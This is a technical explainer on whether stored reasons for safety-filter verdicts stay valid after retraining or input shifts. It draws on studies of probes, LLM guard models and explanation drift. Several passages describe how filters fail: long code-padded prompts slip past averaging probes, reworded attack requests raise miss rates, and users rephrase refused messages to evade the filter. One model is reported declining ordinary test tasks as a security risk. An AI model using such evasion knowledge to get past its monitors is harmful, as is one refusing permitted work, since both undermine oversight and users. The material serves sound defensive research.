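Precedent also has an authority that a stored reason lacks. A court's earlier ruling helps determine the right decision in a later case, while a proved reason shows only what the filter would do. If the toy filter's operator stores "lethal" and "warfarin" as a reason to reject, the store will reject a message from the next worried dog owner who uses those words, just as the filter rejected the first owner's. Deleting the reason wouldn't help, because the filter would then reject the message itself. The operator would have to store an exception that overrides the filter,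 or change the filter.

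## Do reasons carry over to a changed filter or a different one?

Operators often change their filters, for example by lowering a threshold after an incident, adding a rule, or retraining on last month's mistakes. Whether a stored reason still applies depends on which verdicts the change reverses.

Let $f$ be the old filter, $f'$ the new one, and $S$ a sufficient reason for one of $f$'s verdicts. Every case that $S$ covers got that verdict from $f$, so

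$$S \text{ is still sufficient} \iff f'(x') = f(x') \text{ for every } x' \in \text{cov}(S)$$

A reason no longer holds if even one of the cases it covers gets the opposite verdict. The reasons that cover many cases are the most worth storing, but they are therefore also the most vulnerable to a change.

### Filters that only become stricter

If a new filter $f'$ rejects everything that the old filter $f$ rejected, and perhaps more, a stored reason for rejection is still sufficient, because it covers only cases that $f$ rejected. A stored reason for admission may fail, because $f'$ may reject some of the cases it covers. The reverse holds if $f'$ admits everything that $f$ admitted, and perhaps more.

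Take the message filter with four features: credentials ($C$), external destination ($E$), personal data ($P$) and a sender without authorisation ($U$). The operator adds a third rule, which rejects external messages from senders without authorisation:

$$f'(x) = \text{reject} \iff (C \wedge E) \vee (P \wedge U) \vee (E \wedge U)$$

Both stored reasons for rejection, $\{C, E\}$ and $\{P, U\}$, still hold. The stored reason for admission "no credentials, no personal data" covers four cases:

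| Destination | Sender | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Authorised | Admit | Admit |
| Internal | Not authorised | Admit | Admit |
| External | Authorised | Admit | Admit |
| External | Not authorised | Admit | Reject |

The operator has to delete the reason because it is now wrong on the last case. The other three reasons for admission still hold, and together they cover all 8 cases that the new filter admits.

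A reason can remain sufficient but stop being minimal. If the operator instead bans credentials from all messages, $\{C, E\}$ still guarantees a rejection, but $C$ alone is now enough.

The result also applies to reasons with estimated precision. On a fixed distribution of test cases, a stricter filter can't lower the precision of a reason for rejection, because it still rejects every case that the old filter rejected. But advice to a refused user on how to edit a message may stop working, because a stricter filter may reject the edited message too.

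### Why retraining rarely moves a filter in one direction

Lowering a filter's threshold makes it stricter and raising it makes it more permissive, but the scores stay the same. Retraining changes the scores. Suppose the operator retrains the toy poison filter after complaints from dog owners, so that "dog" subtracts 4 points instead of 1, and "rat bait" and "kill" now add 3 points each. The woman's question about her dog now scores 4 and passes, so "lethal" and "warfarin" no longer guarantee a rejection. "How much rat bait would kill a terrier?" used to score 0 but now scores 6 and is rejected, so some reasons for admission no longer hold either.

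The usual way of setting a threshold makes a one-way change even less likely. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, calibrated some classifiers to refuse a fixed share of the WildChat conversations. If two versions of a filter refuse the same number of those conversations, the new version can't refuse any that the old one admitted without admitting just as many that the old one refused.

### Teaching a model to find reasons, then changing the policy

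An operator could also reuse the program that finds the reasons. Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether a model that had learned to explain one rule gate could explain others.

GlassGate is a gate that checks an agent's tool calls using ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. These allow 124,416 combinations, few enough for a program to list every minimal reason for any verdict and grade answers exactly. On average, a rejected request has between three and four misleading values, which match part of some blocking rule but belong to none of the request's minimal reasons.

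In each test, a model saw one request, the verdict and the possible values of each feature, but never the rules. It had thirty turns and two tools. One returned the gate's verdict on an altered request. The other reported whether a proposed set of features was sufficient. The researchers then repeated the test with an instruction to remove any feature that the set didn't need. The table shows how often each general-purpose model found a true minimal reason in 120 tests:

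| Model | Tools only | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 51% |

Sonnet's scores mostly reflect formatting. In 55 of the 120 tests, it replied in prose where the software required a structured action, so the software recorded an empty answer. When it did answer under the instruction, it was right 94% of the time. Claude Opus 5 declined most of the tests, treating them as a security task. It was right in all 21 that it attempted, but those were easier than average.

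The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 worked examples of the deletion algorithm, which removes features one at a time. For comparison, they trained other copies on either 148 examples of the algorithm or 148 correct solutions by Opus and Sonnet. They tested all the trained models on 64 GlassGate requests, then on three public policies that were not used in training. These policies were for a load balancer (which distributes network traffic), a tax-preparation service and a streaming service.

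| Model | GlassGate: sufficient | GlassGate: minimal | New policies: sufficient | New policies: minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, 2,000 algorithm examples | 98% | 92% | 94% | 48% |
| 4B, 148 algorithm examples | 100% | 69% | 98% | 40% |
| 4B, 148 Opus and Sonnet examples | 78% | 53% | 77% | 50% |
| Haiku 4.5 with the instruction | 91% | 81% | 100% | 100% |

On the new policies, the best-trained model still gave sufficient sets of features but often included unnecessary ones. Haiku found a minimal reason in all 47 of its tests. The instruction helped there too, since without it Haiku had succeeded in 44% to 81% of tests, depending on the policy.

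Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that the small model had learned a fixed schedule of checks suited to GlassGate. It made ten checks even on the load-balancer policy, which has three features and needs only three checks. The number of features can't be the whole explanation, because the streaming policy has ten, like GlassGate, and models trained on 148 algorithm examples still found a minimal reason on that policy in only 6% to 31% of tests.

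The reverse experiment gave a similar result. A copy trained on 80 algorithm examples from five public policies found minimal reasons in 92% of tests on those policies and 28% of tests on GlassGate. The untrained model had scored 0% on GlassGate, so some of what the copy learned carried over, but a simple heuristic that changes one feature at a time scored 52%.

Further training by trial and error didn't help, even though the grader made no mistakes. One copy went from 53% to 56% on GlassGate, a difference that could be due to chance, and another fell to 6%. An earlier scoring formula had taught the model to pad its answers, because the reward for citing an extra feature was larger than the penalty.

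These results come from one small model and one hand-written gate. The researchers repeated only the two 148-example training runs with different random starts, and the results varied widely, from 69% to 97% on GlassGate for the algorithm examples. The public policies also mostly had fewer features than GlassGate, which makes Haiku's perfect score less surprising. Most importantly for safety filters, nobody can yet get the exact answers about sufficiency that the second tool gives for a large language-model filter.

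None of these experiments reused a reason from one policy under another. The models queried the new gate for every explanation, so the 94% measures how well the small model used that gate's answers. A GlassGate reason such as "contains credentials, sent by email to a public site" would not apply to a load balancer. Reusing a trained explainer requires consulting the new filter, which reusing a reason is meant to avoid.

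An operator with an exact sufficiency tool may not need a trained explainer either. The deletion algorithm finds a minimal reason on GlassGate in ten checks, and it could also trim any sufficient set that the small model returns.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

A learned filter's reasons might carry over to a new version with the same accuracy. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* by training small networks in groups of 100. The networks in each group had the same design and training data but differed in a random element of training, such as their starting weights.

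On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the networks averaged about 86% accuracy. Yet for up to about half the test images, at least two of the networks with nearly the best accuracy gave different answers. A typical pair, though, could disagree on at most about 28% of the images, because two networks can disagree only where at least one is wrong. On an easier collection of clothing pictures, the share of images with any disagreement was typically below 20%.

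Apicella and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that gave the same answer, using four methods to score each feature's importance. The two networks' most important features often differed. On tabular data, they differed more when the networks had different starting weights than when they saw the training examples in a different order. On images, the source of randomness made less difference. Two filters can therefore agree on a message for different reasons, and a reason from one may not hold for the other when the rest of the message changes.

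This evidence is indirect because importance scores don't show which features are sufficient. Carter, Jain and colleagues studied sufficiency more directly and found that image fragments that were enough for one network to reach its decision usually weren't enough for a second network with the same design.

### Advice that stops working after retraining

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on equally good models, reports that such models often give conflicting importance scores. It also reports that counterfactuals (changed inputs that would get a different decision) often work for one model but fail for another.

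Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, had already tested how such advice survives retraining. They trained a model, generated advice for the people it turned down, retrained it on newer or corrected data, and counted how much of the advice the new model would still refuse. With bail records from 1978 and 1980, the share that failed was:

| Type of model | Advice from integer programming | Advice from a search for the nearest successful change |
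|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| Support vector machine | 3.1% | 100% |
| Small neural network | 19.3% | 91.4% |
| Larger neural network | 0% | 0.1% |
| Random forest | 0.05% | 0.7% |

The logistic regression model's accuracy rose slightly, from 94% to 95.4%, but nearly all of its advice stopped working. Random forests' advice seemed reliable here, but more than a third of it failed on German credit data after researchers corrected coding errors. No type of model or advice was reliable across all the datasets.

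Advice that asks for the smallest change is especially fragile because it leaves people just past the boundary. Rawal and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that cheaper advice is at least as likely to fail. For linear models, they assume that the distance by which people clear the boundary follows an exponential distribution with rate $\rho$. If the boundary then moves against them by $\delta$, the share of advice that fails is

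$$1 - e^{-\rho\delta}$$

The average distance is $1/\rho$, so a move of that size invalidates about 63% of the advice.

A pharmacology student's question containing "lethal", "warfarin" and "dose" scores 8 on the original toy filter. Removing "lethal" lowers the score to 4, which passes until the operator lowers the threshold to 3. If "dose" is removed as well, the score drops to 2 and the question passes at either threshold, but less of it remains.

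Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed allowing for updates in advance. Their method looks for a changed input $x''$ that does well under the worst model change $\delta$ in a set $\Delta$ of plausible changes:

$$x'' = \arg\min_{x''} \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \ell\big(M_\delta(x''), 1\big) + \lambda\, c(x, x'')$$

Here $M_\delta$ is the changed model, $\ell$ is the penalty for missing the favourable decision (labelled 1), $c$ is the cost to the person of making the change, and $\lambda$ weights that cost. Upadhyay and colleagues report that their advice was 67% to 100% robust to retraining. The method protects only against updates about as large as those in $\Delta$, and it approximates complex models with linear ones.

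The same idea could make stored reasons more durable. If every case a reason covers scores more than $m$ above the threshold, the reason will still hold after any update that changes each of those scores by at most $m$ and leaves the threshold alone. In the original toy filter, a message with "lethal" and "warfarin" scores at least 5, only 1 point above the threshold. Adding "dose" to the reason raises the minimum to 7. The longer reason isn't minimal and covers fewer messages, but it would still hold if the threshold rose to 5 or 6, whereas the shorter one would not.

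### How reasons shift during training

A filter's accuracy doesn't reliably show whether its reasons have changed. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, tracked two small language models over five rounds of training. After each round, he scored the importance of every word in the same 500 texts and measured how much the ranking had changed since the last round, which he calls explanation drift.

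In every run, the ranking met his definition of stable at round 3, after which accuracy rose by at most about 1 point. This consistency is less impressive than it seems, because the definition always selects round 3 if drift falls every round. Five rounds give four measurements of drift, and a ranking counts as stable once the average of two consecutive measurements is no higher than the median of all four. When drift falls every round, that median is the average of the second and third measurements, so they are the first pair to meet the definition.

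In his other, more useful experiment, he added a marker that revealed the answer to 80% of the training texts. The marker came to account for a large share of the importance in the models, yet their best accuracy on ordinary text was only about 1 to 4 points lower than without it. An operator who compared only accuracy before and after an update could miss a change like this. Scoring a fixed set of messages after each update, as Dhayalkar did, would give her a better chance of noticing it.

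Some training methods make importance scores more stable. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) retrained networks on shifted data and checked how many of the five most important features stayed in the top five. With a common scoring method, 63% did, compared with 77% for a network designed to respond more smoothly to its inputs. Accuracy on test data was similar.

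The scoring method mattered even more. SmoothGrad, which averages scores over slightly altered copies of the input, gave 94% for the standard network. It may measure importance with less noise, or it may be less sensitive to real changes in the model. An operator who sees stable scores can't tell which is true without testing the reasons on the new filter.

### Giving one language model's explanation to another

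Written rationales seem the easiest kind of reason to carry over because a new filter can take them as text. Two 2026 studies tested this on general language models.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked one model to predict how another would answer a second question about a passage. When the predictor saw the step-by-step reasoning that Llama-3-8B had written for the first question, its predictions of Llama's answers improved by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning improved predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama. That part probably came from information about the passage and the task.

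This is encouraging for someone who wants an explanation that works across filters. But such an explanation may only restate the policy the filters share, which would make it less useful for understanding what is peculiar to one filter.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, gave several models the same reasoning, after removing any explicit statement of the answer. On medical calculations, agreement among the models rose from 25% to 66%, but they also converged on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B was right 43% of the time with its own reasoning, but only 24% with reasoning from a much smaller model.

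If filters behave similarly, an old rationale could lead a new filter to repeat the old filter's mistake. An operator who wants to know whether the new filter independently reaches the same decision should run it without the old rationale in its input.

### Keeping stored reasons up to date

The simplest precaution is to record which filter each reason came from, including the model version, threshold, policy text and the version of any software that extracts the features. If a new detector finds passwords that the old one missed, "contains no credentials" applies to different messages even though the gate's rules are the same. Apicella and colleagues also recommend recording the random settings used in training, because an operator may be unable to recreate an old model without them.

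After an update, the kind of change determines what she needs to recheck:

| Change, with the features unchanged | Reasons for rejection | Reasons for admission |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold or extra blocking rule | Keep | Recheck |
| Higher threshold or extra exemption | Recheck | Keep |
| Retraining, rewritten policy or new filter | Recheck | Recheck |

Rechecking a rule gate's reasons takes one sufficiency check each. For a learned filter, she can first run the new version on a log of past messages and discard any reason that predicts a different verdict from the filter's on a message it covers. This can't prove that the remaining reasons hold, so she would then have to test them on fresh messages. At 59 tests each, 1,000 reasons need 59,000 runs. That takes about 15 minutes for a filter as fast as LEG, but almost a week for one as slow as ARBITER if it handles one message at a time.

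Users may notice a change before the operator explains it. Suppose a contractor without authorisation tries to send a password outside the company, in a message with no personal data. Under the original two rules, deleting the password would be enough to get the message admitted. If the operator adds the third rule before the contractor tries again, the filter will reject the corrected message because he lacks authorisation. Unless he is told about the new rule, he may conclude that the first reason was false.

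Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*, suggest four ways to handle conflicts between new decisions and earlier explanations, though they don't test them. A system can point out the conflict, or point it out and explain it, for example by showing a training example that accounts for the difference. It can constrain retraining so that the new model stays consistent with old explanations. Or it can keep each old explanation as a rule for similar inputs and use the new model for everything else.

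The last two would be risky for a safety filter. If the operator retrained it to stop rejecting outputs for pharmacology students, keeping "lethal" and "warfarin" as a local rule would preserve the mistake. Reusing old reasons for admission could be worse, because it might reopen a gap that the update had closed.

Rawal and colleagues argue that an institution should honour the advice it gave someone when that person reapplies. A lender can do this at some financial cost. If the company in the example added its third rule because contractors were leaking documents, it shouldn't let the message through. It can still tell him that the rule is new and that he now needs authorisation.

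## What happens to stored reasons when the inputs change?

A stored reason can go out of date even if nobody changes the filter, because people start sending it different messages. A hospital might open its pharmacists' chatbot to patients, a company might start selling in Kenya, or users might start pasting in whole documents instead of typing a sentence.

A shift like this can cause three problems. The stored reason may stop predicting the filter's verdict, so it loses precision. It may still predict the verdict but apply to few of the new cases, so it loses coverage. Or the verdict itself may now be wrong, even though the reason still applies to many cases and predicts the verdict as reliably as before.

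### What a proof protects against

In the original toy filter, "lethal" and "warfarin" together guarantee a rejection. Suppose a veterinary practice installs this filter on its website. The pair still guarantees a rejection, but most messages containing it now come from owners whose dogs have eaten rat bait. The policy allows their questions, so most of the rejections that the reason correctly predicts are mistakes. If the practice then attracts clients who write in Spanish, the pair will match almost none of their messages.

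So a proof over all inputs prevents only the loss of precision, and only if the store and the filter extract their features in the same way. Suppose the operator's store of reasons for the message filter that looks for credentials uses a faster password detector than the filter does. The two detectors agree on typed passwords, but then staff start sending screenshots, which only the filter's detector can read. When someone sends a screenshot of a password outside the company, the filter rejects it, but the store finds no credentials or personal data and admits it. The proof is still valid for the features the filter extracts, but the store's features no longer match them.

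### How far precision can fall

Reasons with estimated precision can become less reliable when the inputs change. In the hospital pharmacists' messages, the word "lethal" alone predicted a rejection 98% of the time. Suppose the hospital's heart specialists start using the same chatbot and ask about lethal heart rhythms, without mentioning warfarin or a dose. If the filter then admits 30% of the messages containing "lethal", up from 2%, the reason's precision falls from 98% to 70%, even though neither the filter nor the reason has changed.

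There is a limit to how bad this can get. Divide the cases that a reason covers into kinds. Let $p_k$ be the share of kind $k$ when the operator tested the reason, $q_k$ its share now, and $e_k$ the fraction of that kind on which the filter contradicts the reason. Since no $q_k$ exceeds $p_k$ times the largest ratio,

$$\underbrace{\sum_k q_k e_k}_{\text{new error}} \;\le\; \Big(\max_k \frac{q_k}{p_k}\Big) \underbrace{\sum_k p_k e_k}_{\text{old error}}$$

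The error grows at most by the largest factor by which any covered kind of case became more common. In the hospital, the exceptions became 15 times as common and the error rose from 2% to 30%, which is exactly this limit. If no kind had more than tripled, precision would still be at least 94%. This assumes that $e_k$ stays the same, so each kind must be narrow enough that the shift doesn't change the mix of cases within it.

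An operator can use this to leave a margin for change. If she wants 95% precision even after some kind of case becomes four times as common, she needs 98.75% precision today, which takes 239 tests without a counterexample instead of 59.

The bound is useless for a kind of case that never occurred before, because $p_k$ is then zero and the ratio has no limit. Rare kinds are nearly as big a problem, because a kind that makes up 1% of the covered cases has a 55% chance of not appearing in 59 random tests.

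### Fitting explanations to survive a shift

Some of this loss is avoidable, because an explanation can match a filter perfectly on old cases while relying on the wrong feature. Suppose a company's software attaches credentials only to external messages, and the reason "contains credentials" correctly predicts a rejection every time. Then the company adds a service that sends password resets to its own staff. The filter admits most of these messages, but the stored reason predicts that it will reject them all.

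An example of the same form motivates an early attempt at a remedy, ROPE, from Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*. In their work an explanation is a whole model, simple enough to read, that imitates the classifier. Its fidelity is the share of cases on which the two agree. Most methods maximise fidelity on the data at hand. ROPE looks for the explanation $E$ that does best under the worst shift $\delta$ in a set $\Delta$:

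$$\hat{E} = \arg\min_{E} \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell\big(E(x+\delta),\, f(x+\delta)\big)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ penalises disagreement with the classifier $f$, and $\Delta$ contains shifts that change a few features by a limited amount. In the company's case, one such shift changes the destination but not the credentials. An explanation based only on credentials then disagrees with the filter, so ROPE would favour one that also mentions the destination. The worst single shift for a whole dataset is hard to find, so ROPE uses a separate worst shift for each case, which gives an upper bound on the penalty.

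Lakkaraju and colleagues explained a neural network's decisions on one group of people, such as defendants in one state, and measured fidelity on a second group:

| Method | Bail | School records | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE (an earlier rule-based method) | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
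| ROPE, one linear model | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

Fidelity fell by 0% to 7% of its initial value for the versions of ROPE, 12% to 19% for LIME and SHAP, and 21% to 23% for MUSE.

An explanation can show a small drop and still be poor. ROPE's single linear model lost almost nothing on the bail data, but only because it started so low, and it finished below LIME and SHAP. The version with several rule sets was the best both before and after the shift, but it still disagreed with the network on 22% to 29% of the new cases, far too many for an operator who wants to decide cases without running the filter. ROPE also prepares only for the shifts in $\Delta$, and a change of language alters nearly every word at once.

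### When the concepts themselves drift

Reasons stated in concepts seem more likely to survive a change of wording, since "mentions a poison" could cover "warfarin" in any language. But a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of patterns from activations on one body of text. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that on other text, the directions the model uses turn away from the ones the dictionary describes.

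A direction is a particular combination of activations, and on any body of text a limited number of directions carries most of the activity. Let $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ be the projection onto the main directions in the new text and $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ the projection onto the main directions of the dictionary. Lim and colleagues measure the distance between them,

$$G = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}} \rVert_F$$

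and call it the faithfulness gap. With one direction on each side, at an angle $\theta$, the dictionary misses a share $\sin^2\theta$ of the activity, which is a quarter at 30 degrees. They prove that in general the avoidable loss lies between two fixed multiples of $G^2$. So any misalignment costs something, and a large one can cost a lot.

GAE, the proposed remedy, keeps the part of the autoencoder that measures how strongly each concept is present and adjusts only the dictionary. It first rotates the dictionary onto the directions now in use, choosing the rotation that changes the original least. Then it refits the dictionary's individual patterns by regression, with penalties for moving away from the rotated version. GAE needs about 2,000 unlabelled activation vectors from the new text. It took 2.9 seconds on Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, compared with about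 four hours to train a new dictionary.

To test faithfulness, they removed the 32 most important concepts and measured how far the model's score for its answer fell, on a normalised scale where higher is better. The first six rows use transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders:

| Model and new text | Old dictionary | Best other remedy | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, newer web pages | 1.017 | 1.476 | 1.494 |
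| GPT-2, financial filings | 1.025 | 1.542 | 1.618 |
| GPT-2, prompts that induce false answers | 0.737 | 0.921 | 0.963 |
| Pythia-1.4B, newer web pages | 1.091 | 1.315 | 1.354 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 0.828 | 1.297 | 1.652 |
| Pythia-1.4B, prompts that induce false answers | 1.021 | 1.530 | 1.693 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompts that induce false answers | 0.789 | 0.791 | 0.794 |

These comparisons use only the new text, so they measure the gain from adapting the dictionary but not the loss caused by the shift. The gain on Llama-3.1-8B, by far the largest of the three models, was under 1%. The geometry can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers applied only the rotation to GPT-2, the gap closed completely but the faithfulness score on the false-answer prompts fell from 0.74 to 0.44.

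However, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an account of work that Anthropic first published in 2024, reports that concepts learned only from text also responded to images. The researchers call this observation very preliminary. Even if a concept still responds to a new kind of input, it might contribute differently to the filter's verdict.

Drift can invalidate a stored reason by changing the remainder $r$, the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't capture. In the earlier example of a linear probe, "poison" and "asks for an amount" guaranteed at least 5 points against a threshold of 4, assuming the remainder added nothing. If the remainder subtracts 2 points on some new kind of text, the score can fall to 3, and the probe then admits the message. Realigning the dictionary doesn't make the stored reason valid again. The concept strengths $a_j$ stay the same, but the patterns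 $v_j$ change, and so do the points $W^\top v_j$ that each concept is worth, so the operator would have to recompute her reasons.

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a way to trace such failures in a probe that takes the concept strengths as its inputs. The change in the probe's score between an original text and an altered one is exactly

$$\sum_j w_j\,\delta_j$$

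where $w_j$ is the probe's weight on concept $j$ and $\delta_j$ is the change in that concept's strength. If the alteration caused an error, one can look for a small set of concepts whose original strengths would be enough to undo it.

### Safety filters on unfamiliar inputs

No published study tests ROPE or GAE on a safety filter. Studies of safety filters mostly measure verdicts. A fall in accuracy shows that more verdicts are wrong, but not whether stored reasons still predict the filter's verdicts, because a filter can follow a reason exactly while making more mistakes.

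Length has produced some of the largest failures. Kramár and colleagues placed requests for help with cyberattacks in very long prompts made up mostly of computer code, and compared the results with short requests:

| Filter | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
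| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest ten-token stretch | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| One probe using the highest single tokens | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging explains the first row. If 50 tokens out of 900,000 look harmful, they get only about 0.006% of the weight in the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but this wasn't enough without long training examples, which made training 22 times as expensive. Looking for the worst stretch of ten tokens worked nearly as well without long examples. Looking for the worst single tokens could flag harmless prompts, presumably because almost any prompt of that length contains a few tokens that look bad.

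Suppose the operator had stored "asks for working attack code" as a reason for the attention probe to reject a request. On long prompts, the probe would admit most of the requests that match this reason. The reason would lose its precision, even though those requests should be rejected and the probe would be wrong to admit them. Low precision shows that a reason and a filter disagree, but someone still has to find out which is wrong.

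For language, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested filters on conversations in ten African languages. They started from questions by 155 experts from six African countries, such as doctors, teachers and lawyers, and had language models write a policy and two conversations for each, one that followed the policy and one that broke it. This table gives the F1 of the verdicts:

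| Filter | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

When the policy was also translated, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard's score fell far more than the smaller one's. PolyGuard's score didn't fall, but it started so low that CultureGuard still scored higher even after its own drop. Abdullahi and colleagues used machine translation and discarded translations that scored badly, but some of the losses may come from errors they missed.

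*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on another filter, makes the same point about English scores. A filter can do well in English and much worse in other languages because its training never tested the boundary between safe and unsafe in those languages. HaloGuard's developers measure performance in 17 languages at every major stage of training and treat the gap from English as a warning sign.

A filter's performance also depends on the topic. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test set not to be confused with the PolyGuard filter, compares 19 filters across eight areas of use, such as social media. Each filter was strong in some areas and weak in others, but results within an area were consistent. For example, a filter that did well on private messages also tended to do well on community posts and streaming. This suggests that an operator can learn something about how a filter will perform in a new use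 from its results in a closely related one.

Even rewording an answer can reverse a filter's verdict. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open-source filters on reworded chatbot answers. One filter scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 0.98 for safety but scored a differently worded refusal 0.41, low enough to count as unsafe. Between 36% and 75% of the answers that a filter had confidently called unsafe had at least one rewording that it called safe. Fewer than 1% of the answers it had confidently called safe had a rewording that it called unsafe.

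The high figures need some caution because a small language model both wrote the rewordings and checked that their meaning hadn't changed. The confidently unsafe group may also have contained few answers, given percentages such as 50, 60 and 75, and the chance of finding at least one reversal rises with the number of rewordings. Still, a stored reason such as "the answer declines to help" would predict that the filter admits both refusals, when the filter rejects one of them.

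Pinneri and Louizos then trained the filters to give all versions of an answer similar scores, which reduced the reversals. They also tested styles absent from the training, including legal jargon and pirate talk. On these styles, the larger LLaMA Guard's reversals of confidently unsafe verdicts fell from 58% to 37%, but its reversals of confidently safe ones rose from 6% to 10%. For the larger Granite Guardian, reversals of confidently unsafe verdicts also fell, while reversals of confidently safe ones rose from 19% to 27%.

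Explanations have been studied much less. One of the few measurements on a safety filter comes from LEG, whose marks could deteriorate much more than its verdicts on unfamiliar datasets. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examines the rationales of hate-speech classifiers when someone swaps the identity terms in a sentence.

### People who reword on purpose

The filter itself causes some changes in the inputs. When it refuses a message, the user rewrites the message and tries again, whether she is a pharmacology student with an honest question or someone who wants to poison a relative. If she knows the reason for the refusal, she will probably change the features it mentions, and the stored reason will then match fewer messages.

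The precision bound also offers no reassurance against deliberate rewording. In ordinary traffic, a kind of message that makes up 2% of the total may become two or three times as common. But someone looking for a way past the filter can send only that kind, which makes it 50 times as common among her messages.

Every filter that Kramár and colleagues tested missed some attack requests that a language model had reworded. The probe that uses ten-token stretches missed 8.6% of the short attack requests as first written and 42.5% after rewording. Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate rose from 8.6% to 20.7%. The researchers doubt that anyone can fully solve the problem.

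### How an operator can notice

No single check finds all three kinds of damage:

| Check | Lost precision | Lost coverage | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting how often stored reasons match | No | Yes | No |
| Comparing explanations on old and new cases | Possible warning | Possible warning | Possible warning |
| Running the filter on a sample of reused verdicts | Yes | No | No |
| Sending uncovered cases to the filter | No | Limits the harm | No |
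| Asking people to label new cases | Partly | No | Yes |

Counting how often stored reasons match new cases takes almost no effort. If the share of cases decided by a match falls from 30% to 5%, the stored reasons have lost coverage. A sudden rise is also worth checking, because it means some kind of covered case has become more common.

Comparing explanations can reveal changes that neither the inputs nor the verdicts show clearly. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, compute importance scores for a set of old cases and a set of new ones, then train a second classifier to predict which set a case came from using only those scores. If the classifier does no better than guessing (an AUROC of about 0.5), the original model is treating the new cases like the old ones. If it does better, the classifier's weights show which features are responsible.

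Shapley values are importance scores that add up to the difference between the model's output for a case and its average output. Two cases with different outputs must therefore have different scores, but two cases with the same output can also have different scores. Suppose a model adds two numbers, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. If the two ranges swap, the distribution of totals stays the same, but each number's contribution changes.

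In another experiment, two features kept the same individual distributions but became slightly correlated. With 50,000 samples, a standard statistical test on either feature alone detected no change, while the same test on the importance scores clearly detected one. The method also ignores changes in features that the model doesn't use, which should reduce false alarms.

Mougan and colleagues designed their method for tables of data, so applying it to messages would take some adaptation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes using dictionaries of concepts for the related task of spotting unfamiliar inputs. With either method, the operator can't tell from an alarm what has gone wrong. At the veterinary practice, "dog" would matter in far more messages, which would show that the traffic had changed, but the pair "lethal" and "warfarin" would still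 predict every verdict correctly.

### Rechecking and falling back

The operator can measure precision directly by running the full filter on a random sample of the cases that stored reasons have decided and counting the disagreements. A large drop shows up within a few rechecks. If a reason's precision has fallen to 70%, the chance that ten rechecks of its decisions find no disagreement is under 3%.

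Because the rechecks are spread over many reasons, a faulty reason can take days or weeks to detect. Suppose the operator uses 1,000 stored reasons, all equally often, to decide 300,000 cases a day, and rechecks 1% of those cases. Each reason then gets three rechecks a day. A reason with 70% precision will probably produce a disagreement within a day or two, but in the meantime it will give the wrong prediction on about 90 cases a day. A reason whose precision has fallen only to 98% will take about 17 days on average to produce a disagreement. Reasons that seldom match a case need a higher sampling rate, or the operator may wait months to learn anything about them.

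Sending every uncovered case to the full filter limits the harm from lost coverage, but it doesn't help when a case matches a bad stored reason, because the filter never runs on that case. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built has a similar weakness. It sends only the cases with middling probe scores, about 8% of the total, to a language model. Its error rate was lower than that of the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide. But if the probe gives a long attack a confidently low score, the language model never checks it.

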